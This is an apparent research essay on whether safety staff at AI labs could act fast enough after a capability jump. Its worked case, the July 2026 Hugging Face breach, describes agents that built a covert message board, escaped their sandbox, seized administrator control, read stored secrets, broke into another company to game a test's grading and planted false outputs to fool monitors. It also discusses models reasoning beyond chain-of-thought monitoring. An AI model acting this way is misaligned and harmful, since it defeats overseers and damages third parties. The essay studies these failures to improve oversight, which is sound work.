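The rewrite took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. No public evidence connects the two events, and a rewrite of that size must have begun well before. Still, the coincidence shows that a rule can disappear when it is about to matter. An employee worried about Mythos Preview that day could no longer point to an unconditional promise to pause.

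The exception for competition would matter least in the situation the insider argument describes. If capability jumped only inside Anthropic, the company would have a significant lead, at least for a while, and competition would not be a reason to refuse to pause. It would be a reason if rivals were a month or two behind, as they are in the AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*. The company's leaders would then have to judge the size of their lead during the jump, and they would have a strong interest in concluding that it was small.

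Five months after the rewrite, Amodei signed a petition describing the same difficulty, that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. His signature is consistent with the new policy, since both treat a pause as something for competitors to agree on. Anthropic's halts in August show that a company can interrupt risky work without a pledge to do so, but they were short, confined to particular environments, and gave rivals little time to catch up.

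### The decisions compared

The table shows the number of days between each decision and the event that prompted it. For Brockman's donation, the count starts with the first press report of staff unease. Companies seldom publish exact dates, so some figures are upper limits.

| Decision | Trigger | Who decided | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of Altman, November 2023 | His dismissal, then a letter from over 700 staff | OpenAI's board | 5, or 2 from the letter |
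| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattering replies in public use | OpenAI | 4 |
| Loss of three days' training on Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Odd comments in the model's output | Anthropic | about 3 |
| End of the pledge to pause, February 2026 | Competition | Anthropic | unclear |
| Retreat from the Illinois liability shield, May 2026 | Criticism by staff and outsiders | OpenAI | about 30 |
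| Statement on the super PAC, June 2026 | Staff meeting in May | OpenAI | 31 at most |
| Halt to cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, August 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Anthropic | 32 at most after it disclosed them |
| Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyber abilities near a set threshold | OpenAI | 25 from the first warning |
| Pause in work with tools on the most capable models, September 2026 | Agent that evaded an internet filter | OpenAI | 5 at most |
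| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Internal tests of whether it kept within its authority | OpenAI | unclear |
| End of Brockman's donations, September 2026 | Staff unease and political criticism | Brockman | about 230 |

The assumption that insiders can get a decision in a week looks reasonable when there is a visible fault. OpenAI and Anthropic acted within about five days in three such cases. Staff pressure worked that fast only in November 2023, when nine in ten employees took part. The two policy decisions of May and June took about a month each. If a decision took that long, insiders would complete all four steps in roughly 44 days, within a two-month window. If it took as long as Brockman's retreat, they would need 244 days and miss the window by six months.

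These figures probably understate what staff achieve informally. A petition with a thousand names makes the news, but an employee who quietly persuades a research director to delay an experiment leaves no public trace. The table also omits failures, such as warnings that leaders ignored or test results they explained away, because companies rarely announce them. In every case listed, the company's own leaders made the final decision, not a regulator or outside assessor, though outsiders helped bring about several of the decisions.

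Every documented success of staff pressure was collective, so these cases offer little evidence of what one more worried employee would achieve. Any one of the 700 signatories in November 2023 could have stayed silent without changing the outcome. A recruit to a lab adds one name to such a list, which makes a difference only if the leadership was already about to give way. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers with far more influence, but it comes from their scientific standing, which a typical new member of a safety team lacks. Employees may also lose influence. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, and it told The Wall Street Journal for *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* that the reason was mishandling sensitive information, not raising concerns.

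One person may matter more when a test or an incident starts the process. Somebody wrote the evaluation that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and somebody looked at the logs of the agent that had got past the filter. If those people had been less careful, OpenAI might have acted later or not at all. The companies don't say in their accounts who they were or whether a colleague would have found the same thing, so these cases are a reason to expect individual influence but don't show how large it was. A careful employee can also influence a decision months before a jump, by getting a threshold or a mandatory check into the company's rules while nobody is in a hurry.

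Few of the decisions concerned a training run in progress, and none of the four that followed staff pressure did. Those four were about who should lead the company, what it should say about laws, and where its president should send his money. Three of the others interrupted training, and each time the staff could point to misbehaviour, such as comments addressed to an imaginary reviewer or an agent outside its permitted network. A capability jump might produce no such misbehaviour, only higher scores and better work, and most people at the lab would be pleased.

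Astra's rating is the only decision in the table triggered by a rise in dangerous ability alone, and it ended in a restricted release. OpenAI could act on the rise because it had already defined what counted as Critical. It is harder to define such a threshold for a general improvement in a model's research ability. Pachocki tries to do so by proposing shared limits on log-perplexity, which would let a lab stop at an agreed value without first having to show that anything had gone wrong.

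## Being trusted with the response: what leaders grant safety staff and withdraw

Once a lab's leaders decide to act on a jump, someone has to switch the model off or restrict who can use it, search weeks of logs, and test whether the model is safe to bring back. The insider argument depends on the assumption that leaders will give this work to their own safety staff because they already trust them.

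Leaders can show trust in safety researchers by listening to them, giving them resources or giving them authority. A leader who listens reads the researchers' memos and may change course because of them. Resources are staff, access to models and computing power. Researchers with authority can stop a training run or block a launch without having to persuade anyone first. Leaders can grant any one of these without the others, and they give up the least by listening. In *AI 2027*, the leadership listens to the alignment researchers with interest, but the researchers have no authority, so Agent-4 stays in use.

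At OpenAI, some formal authority belongs to people who are not employees. When the company made its Safety and Security Committee independent in September 2024, it said the committee, then made up of outside directors, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. That power concerned releases, but a jump might happen in a model the company never planned to release.

### Ten worried people in a careless company

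In his January 2025 post *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris tries to work out what safety staff could do with very little trust of any kind. He distinguishes four levels of caution. The most careful developer wants less than a 1 per cent chance that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and less than a 5 per cent chance even if a model tries fairly hard to get round the safeguards. Next come a reasonable developer in a great hurry and an unreasonable one in a great hurry. The fourth is a developer that is in an existential war and considers defeat by the enemy as bad as an AI takeover.

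The ten work for the unreasonable developer in a hurry, which talks about AI risk but does not take seriously the possibility that its own models might scheme against it. The company resembles a start-up in that people who want something done can usually just do it, so the ten are fairly free to act. However, they have little political capital and have to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to fire them.

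Their safety measures therefore have to fit within their small computing budget and place almost no burden on colleagues, because the company will undo anything that makes someone else's work harder. The ten can run complicated procedures inside their own team, but whatever they ask of other teams has to be very simple.

Within these limits, Shlegeris thinks they could gather concrete evidence of danger, make it harder for a model to escape, and work towards a model they would be comfortable handing the research over to. He says ten such people would be much better than none. He does not think they could do it alone, because he expects far more worried people outside the company than inside it, and he wants outsiders to develop techniques that the ten can import. His view is the weak claim, in which outsiders do much of the work beforehand.

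The two conditions rule out most of the measures a jump would require. Halting a training run is expensive and disrupts everybody's work. Ten people who keep their place by being cheap and unobtrusive are in no position to demand a halt, and might lose their place by trying. A commenter on the post suggested that a company might conclude that people who worry about misalignment are always causing problems, and stop hiring them.

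### How much computing power the ten would get

Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten safety staff having 3 per cent of the company's computing power, though they would make up 1 per cent of its researchers if it had about 1,000. A commenter who had argued for the higher figure thought the ten could get more than their share by headcount because much of what they wanted, such as monitoring how staff use a model, would be obviously reasonable from several points of view.

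Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, also started from 1 per cent but put the ten's share at perhaps 0.3 per cent. He reasoned that they would not be a capabilities team, which needs a lot of computing power, and that their work should be less useful to the company than the other researchers' work, or the others would already be doing it. He thought a well-chosen group might get 1 per cent but saw no reason to assume that the ten would be well chosen.

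The difference matters if the team has to test a model before the lab can use it again. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and the tests take 12,000 chip-days, both invented figures. Under the times assumed earlier, insiders need 17 days to notice the jump, understand it and get a decision.

| Share of computing power | Chips | Days of testing | Insiders finish on day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 3,000 | 4 | 21 |
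| 1 per cent | 1,000 | 12 | 29 |
| 0.3 per cent | 300 | 40 | 57 |

With 0.3 per cent of the chips, the safety staff would finish three days before a two-month window closed, and any delay in getting the decision could use up those three days. If the leadership lent them a tenth of the chips for the emergency, the tests would take little more than a day. A team's ordinary budget therefore matters less than whether the leadership would raise it during a jump. Shah did not think the dispute over the number was crucial either, because people can do useful safety work with 0.3 per cent.

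He objected much more strongly to the second condition. He thought almost no useful measures would leave everyone else's work untouched, because large companies run complicated systems and even collecting information means bothering other people. Another commenter agreed, adding that in such companies a system that barely works counts as working, so anyone who wants to change it needs to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

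One reply was that Shah relied too much on his experience of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. He conceded this was possible but said he would bet that more staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree with him than disagree. He allowed a partial exception for checking records of internal use after the fact. That would add some work, though probably not much, and the company might find the same analysis useful.

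Anthropic has since put a far heavier burden on its staff by freezing its training environments for a month. Shah's objection therefore applies mostly to careless companies. At a lab whose leaders want the work done, safety staff can burden their colleagues because they act with the leaders' authority.

### The fifth that OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

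The words "secured to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. If it meant a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company's stock of chips tripled every year, the team's share would fall to 6.7 per cent after one year, 2.2 per cent after two and 0.7 per cent after three. Even if OpenAI kept its promise in full, the team's share would end up in the range Shah and Shlegeris were debating.

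By most accounts OpenAI did not keep its pledge. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to getting the promised fifth and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought that 3 per cent of a lab's computing power was probably more than the original pledge. OpenAI has not published figures for what the team used, so outsiders cannot say how large the shortfall was.

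Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman, the chief executive, replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do, but by then the team no longer existed.

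Sutskever had also voted as a director to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though he soon regretted it and signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. Nothing published shows how far this affected the team's budget, but it meant that for its last six months the team had a leader whose relations with the chief executive were badly damaged.

The team had been promised resources but had no authority to collect them. It had to request chips each time from the people who also decided how many the product and research teams would get. A lab could similarly promise to set aside chips for safety staff to use in an emergency after a jump in capability, but it would have to honour that promise just when the chips were most valuable to everyone else.

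### What resigning achieves

People who lose confidence in a lab's leaders can go elsewhere, but founding a company is too slow a response to a sudden jump in capability at the old one. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former colleagues. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to take people one trusted and pursue one's own vision. The founders gained authority over safety that they had not had at OpenAI, but Anthropic did not release its first Claude model until March 2023.

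Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His resignation made the dispute over computing power public but did not restore the team.

Few people who leave over safety do so purely in protest. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, one participant who had talked to many of them said that most had found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. Another counted around six who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One former employee wrote that the leadership's untrustworthiness had been a significant factor in leaving, but the company's safety policies had not. Staff who do not trust the leadership are unlikely to stay until a jump in capability.

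A participant who had talked to people who had left usually advised others not to leave a company with very few safety staff. If a company has ten such staff and one resigns, it loses a tenth of the people who would act. The advice did not apply to Anthropic, where one departure makes less difference because many others would try to implement sensible safety measures.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 fits that reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal, he left days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in, with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Colleagues who stayed endorsed the warning, so Anthropic still had people who shared his view. The newspaper adds that after he left, Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing AI research. This is weak evidence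 of his influence, because Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July (Fortune, 2026).

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. Until then the company had trusted all three. Korbak was its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in, Balesni was working on industry-wide commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and Wang had once had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting.

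Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. Wang and senior researchers at several labs were co-authors. They argued that this reasoning gave a rare view of how AI agents make decisions, and that developers should preserve it.

Astra made the subject urgent, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains the technical change. An ordinary language model passes information forward through a series of layers and then produces a token, a short piece of text. Astra has recurrent depth, which means it sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one and uses some layers twice before it writes anything. A model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 while needing less memory, but it can also do more of its thinking without writing it down.

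OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that people's ability to monitor the model's reasoning had decreased substantially. One independent test found that Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without any written reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 completed 20 per cent of such tasks, for example, Astra would complete about 68 per cent. Pachocki replied in September that the computation in OpenAI's current models was no more than twice as deep as in GPT-4. Critics were more worried about later models, which might loop much further.

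That summer Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal that companies should avoid such designs. The Wall Street Journal reports that Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

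On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI had opened an inquiry into the leak. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source. They called in the three researchers, among others, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt, whom METR had hired as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation, denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three say they have never shared confidential information outside the company.

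A week later OpenAI called them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak wrote in a post, reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says that talking to METR was his job, but that the way he had done it was the only reason he was given for his firing. He also says nobody put anything in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

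Wang was accused of opening an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting work, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

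On 8 October the three published a letter to the company's board members and safety committees. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field, and set clear rules for working with outside groups. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. It strongly agreed with the recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. But it stood by the dismissals, citing "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

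The three safety researchers OpenAI fired think they know the real reason. Korbak believes he was fired for spending months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), thinks they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Wiblin considers the reasons OpenAI gave them weak, and finds it suspicious that they were given different reasons in simultaneous meetings.

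OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

OpenAI's account is not implausible, though. Somebody had told a news site about the design of its most valuable model. The company had not approved Signal for work, let alone with disappearing messages, although Korbak calls such messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI also had another reason to fear spies, because weeks earlier police had arrested a man accused of bugging one of its meeting rooms.

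The company had also tolerated a lot of open criticism. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces a post in which Balesni, while still an employee, put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 per cent. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. He had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access, and OpenAI then put him on the team that worked with METR. Up to that point, at least, he had kept the company's trust despite disagreeing with it.

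Outsiders cannot settle the matter from OpenAI's denial, as Understanding AI points out, because a company that had retaliated would have had every reason to deny it. The point can be put in terms of probability. Let r be the probability someone gives to retaliation before hearing the denial, and let a and b be the chances of a denial with and without retaliation. The probability afterwards is

r′ = r·a / (r·a + (1 − r)·b)

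If OpenAI would issue a denial in either case, a and b are both close to 1 and r′ equals r. People would learn more from a specific accusation that the three could confirm or rebut. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which act got him fired and looked worse when he published it, so it may have learned to say less. He also acknowledges that there can be legal and ethical reasons for silence.

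The remaining staff have to decide what to do without knowing which account is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and Mowshowitz found that people still at OpenAI were saying nothing publicly about the case, which could mean fear, loyalty or legal advice. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers also wanted the company to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight.

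OpenAI fired the three less than a week into that pause, during the closest thing to an emergency response it had ever mounted. One of them had handled the outside investigation of its worst incident. If the company had good grounds, even well-informed safety staff can prove unsuitable for the work at a critical time; if it did not, leaders can withdraw trust from staff who have done nothing wrong. In either case, the insider argument depends on staff having their leaders' trust, and they can lose it within a week.

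### A similar proposal from the chief scientist

While the three were losing their jobs, OpenAI's chief scientist was publicly arguing for restraint. On 6 September, days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results had convinced him that OpenAI could scale up reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, wondering how to alert people to what was coming. The public saw the first of those models more than a year later.

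On 22 November he went further, writing in the essay that disclosed OpenAI's log-perplexity figures that developers should commit to common limits they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One example, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), is an alternative to the systems that search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

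Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and hoped labs would agree on common limits. Outsiders who often criticise the company also welcomed it. Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo thanking OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and Ajeya Cotra of METR hoping other companies would follow.

Nobody has had to give anything up yet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date, and no other lab has to agree. The figures are also hard to turn into a common rule. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own internal code, and Mowshowitz points out that labs use different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), which changes the scores.

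Pachocki, like Balesni, proposed that competing companies agree not to go past a certain point while people's ability to monitor the models lagged behind. Both also had to deal with confidential information. Pachocki concedes that his figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. A chief scientist can take part in that judgment and publish the result under the company's name, while a researcher several levels down who wants to discuss model designs with outsiders has to rely on permissions that somebody may later interpret differently.

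Altman's praise therefore shows that a safety argument can succeed when someone with authority makes it. It is weak evidence of how leaders treat dissent, because Pachocki was developing a position Altman had already taken in July.

### Arguing early and being trusted later

Worried employees face a dilemma before any jump. If they argue often, they may lose their jobs or their access before the moment when they would be most useful. If they keep quiet, they may still be there, but the leadership will have no particular reason to listen to them. Suppose that each open disagreement carries a chance q of costing an employee their position. The chance of still holding it after n disagreements is

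(1 − q)^n

If q, the chance of losing one's job over each disagreement, is 2 per cent, an employee has an 82 per cent chance of still being there after ten disagreements. If q is 5 per cent, the chance is 60 per cent after ten disagreements and 36 per cent after twenty. Nobody knows the value of q, and it surely differs between a technical quarrel in an internal channel and a conversation with an outside investigator. Korbak kept his job after his criticisms on X and his complaint about METR's access, but OpenAI later dismissed him and gave his communications with METR as the reason.

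A company can lower q by writing down what its staff may say and to whom. Korbak had no such rules for dealing with METR when he needed them because, as he and his colleagues wrote, OpenAI was developing its procedures during the investigation. They asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, so that nobody would have to guess. In its public reply, OpenAI promised contracts with assessors but did not say what its own employees may tell them.

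## A worked case: the July 2026 Hugging Face breach, step by step

The breach of July 2026, which OpenAI's staff neither wanted nor expected, is the nearest thing to a capability jump with a known date. The company was measuring how well its AI agents could hack, using a test called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of their safeguards to see their full ability. From 11 to 13 July, hundreds of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, while looking for a way to pass the test.

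Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Until they reached another company's servers, only OpenAI's staff could have seen what they were doing. Insiders therefore had most of the advantages attributed to them in the argument that only they can act.

### Three warnings that staff saw

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents began leaving notes for one another in May on an internal server that supplied them with software, and the notes grew into a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Agents had first gained internet access by 26 May, 46 days before the attack.

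On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responding staff traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. Staff understood much of the problem with 14 days left to act, but they let the agents continue.

The agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. When responders investigated the next day, they found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

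The leaders of the July response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, although colleagues had identified it eight days earlier. Several groups of staff each knew part of the explanation, but nobody put the parts together. One team's warning failed to reach another team in six weeks, whereas the insider argument assumes that news travels quickly and informally between colleagues.

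OpenAI's post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Companies have little reason to invent such failures, so what OpenAI admits is probably accurate, though it may have left out other failures.

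OpenAI also had automatic monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it ran them mainly on the work it considered riskiest, and they did not cover this test. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called keeping close track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would handle a different kind of surprise.

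### How the two companies found the link

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, two days after the break-in began, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. According to OpenAI's own account (2026), Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies' security teams shared their findings, and was already reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models.

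OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The break-in had begun six days earlier, and the people who asked did not suspect that OpenAI was the source.

OpenAI's discovery started with a separate alert about its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool reported unusual activity involving the rebuilt server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. That was faster than the earlier estimates, which counted every step in days, but in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took administrator control of a research cluster.

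The responders stopped the runs before they knew that the agents had attacked anyone else. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had stolen them, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held evidence the other needed, and they connected the intrusion to the agents within a day of OpenAI's alert. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

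Hugging Face protected itself faster than OpenAI found the cause, but it could not switch the agents off. Between 13 and 19 July, after losing access to Hugging Face, agents moved further into OpenAI's own network.

### When the training pause began

OpenAI's staff blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July. The company also stopped using its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model and related models, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of that model and models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more little-used version of the model family that the shutdown had missed.

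The wider training pause is harder to date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. It described the halt in the past tense but gave no start date. If the two weeks had ended by 18 August, the halt must have begun by 4 August. It presumably did not begin before 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so the decision would have come 0 to 15 days after that discovery.

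Fortune (2026), in an article on the similar pause at Anthropic, says that OpenAI's pause took place in August. If the whole pause fell in August, it began between the 1st and the 4th, and the decision would have taken 12 to 15 days. But Fortune may have been using the date of the announcement.

OpenAI attributed the pause to both the breach and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, but the breach was probably the main trigger. The company dates its determination about Astra to 7 August, at least three days after the pause must have begun, though executives may have seen preliminary results earlier. It was less definite about whether the breach prompted the new safeguards it introduced at the same time. According to Forlini, it told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

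OpenAI does not say who ordered the pause. It says teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, and the company briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee. No published evidence suggests that staff had to threaten or petition anyone, as they did in earlier disputes. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

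The pause did not cover all research, and OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted this run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. That was 39 days after OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face and 10 days after it announced the pause. OpenAI itself judged whether the run met the requirements. The incident that led to the broader September pause came 23 days after the restart.

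The table counts days from the start of the attack on 11 July. Negative numbers are days before it.

| Date | Decision or event | Who acted | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees the message board and forbidden internet use | OpenAI staff | about −46 |
| 27 June | On-call staff advise against stopping the test | OpenAI staff | −14 |
| 5 July | Responders take the compromised server offline | OpenAI staff | −6 |
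| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI staff | −4 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | The victim | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | The victim | 5 |
| 19 July | Responders begin stopping the runs | OpenAI staff | 8 |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | OpenAI staff and the victim | 9 |
| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the research model | OpenAI | 14 |
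| 29 July | OpenAI agrees to an outside investigation | OpenAI and outsiders | 18 |
| 20 July to 4 August | The two-week training pause begins | OpenAI's leadership | 9 to 24 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause | OpenAI's leadership | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators publish their reports | OpenAI and outsiders | 46 |
| 28 August | The largest run restarts | OpenAI's leadership | 48 |

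### Six days in OpenAI's offices

The Decoder reported that after the breach, METR publicly urged AI companies to let independent researchers investigate such incidents. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

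The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site, starting on the evening of 29 July. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, and again on 15 and 16 August, because they had pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit OpenAI added 1,196 more, which it had found with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some were duplicates, so the total rose to about 1,300, more than four times the original number.

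They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and talked at some length to nine OpenAI researchers. Their main contact there was Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The investigators needed the models because they could not have read the transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million, the whole set would total 6.5 billion tokens, and a person reading 330 tokens (about 250 words) a minute would need about 37 years without a break. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, so one pass through a set that size would take about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

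They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers.

On 21 July OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to obtain the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the test marked their answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but they expected the marking to detect this. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

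That correction came 36 days after OpenAI's first public explanation, and outsiders contributed a good deal to it. It did not change the immediate response, because OpenAI could stop the agents without knowing their motive. The motive mattered for the repairs, because a company that thinks the agents were trying to steal answers might hide the answers better without fixing the agents' habit of trying to outwit the grading.

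The investigators could not check everything they were told or shown. OpenAI had locked away the research model, so they couldn't rerun it under different conditions. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but could not search for it themselves. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false outputs that agents had planted while practising how to fool the marking. The investigators found small, obvious examples but could not rule out subtler ones.

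Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the transcripts. They report that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

The agreement also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. This excluded the May warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had investigated and repaired the damage. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that any removal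 important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

These restrictions affect the timeline above more than the findings about the agents. Two dates, the cut-off and the disclosure, come from Hugging Face, but almost everything about what OpenAI's staff saw and decided comes from OpenAI alone. The outsiders who spent six days in its offices had no mandate to ask why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

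### The measured times and the three windows

The first sign that staff are known to have seen came in late May, and the break-in began on 11 July, which left about 46 days to prevent it. OpenAI's responders, who had the best access, began stopping the runs on 19 July, about 54 days after that sign and eight days after the break-in began. Their response did not meet the earlier condition that R(insiders) ≤ W, because R(insiders) was about 54 days and W was about 46.

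The late-May sign may be too early a starting point. It came from different training and test runs, and OpenAI has no evidence that agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May was connected to the July attack. But if the count starts from the alert of 27 June, which concerned the same test, the window shrinks to 14 days and the time to the first stop to 22, so the insiders still miss the window by eight days.

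The next table gives the number of days from three possible starting points to each stage of OpenAI's response.

| Starting point | Break-in begins | Staff begin stopping the runs | OpenAI ends all use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May, a team sees the board | 46 | 54 | 60 |
| 27 June, a security alert | 14 | 22 | 28 |
| 11 July, the break-in | 0 | 8 | 14 |

If a jump left one week to act, a response at OpenAI's speed would be too late from any starting point. Even counting from the break-in, OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs on day 8. Hugging Face, an outsider, acted within two days, so it responded fastest on the narrower task of protecting its own systems.

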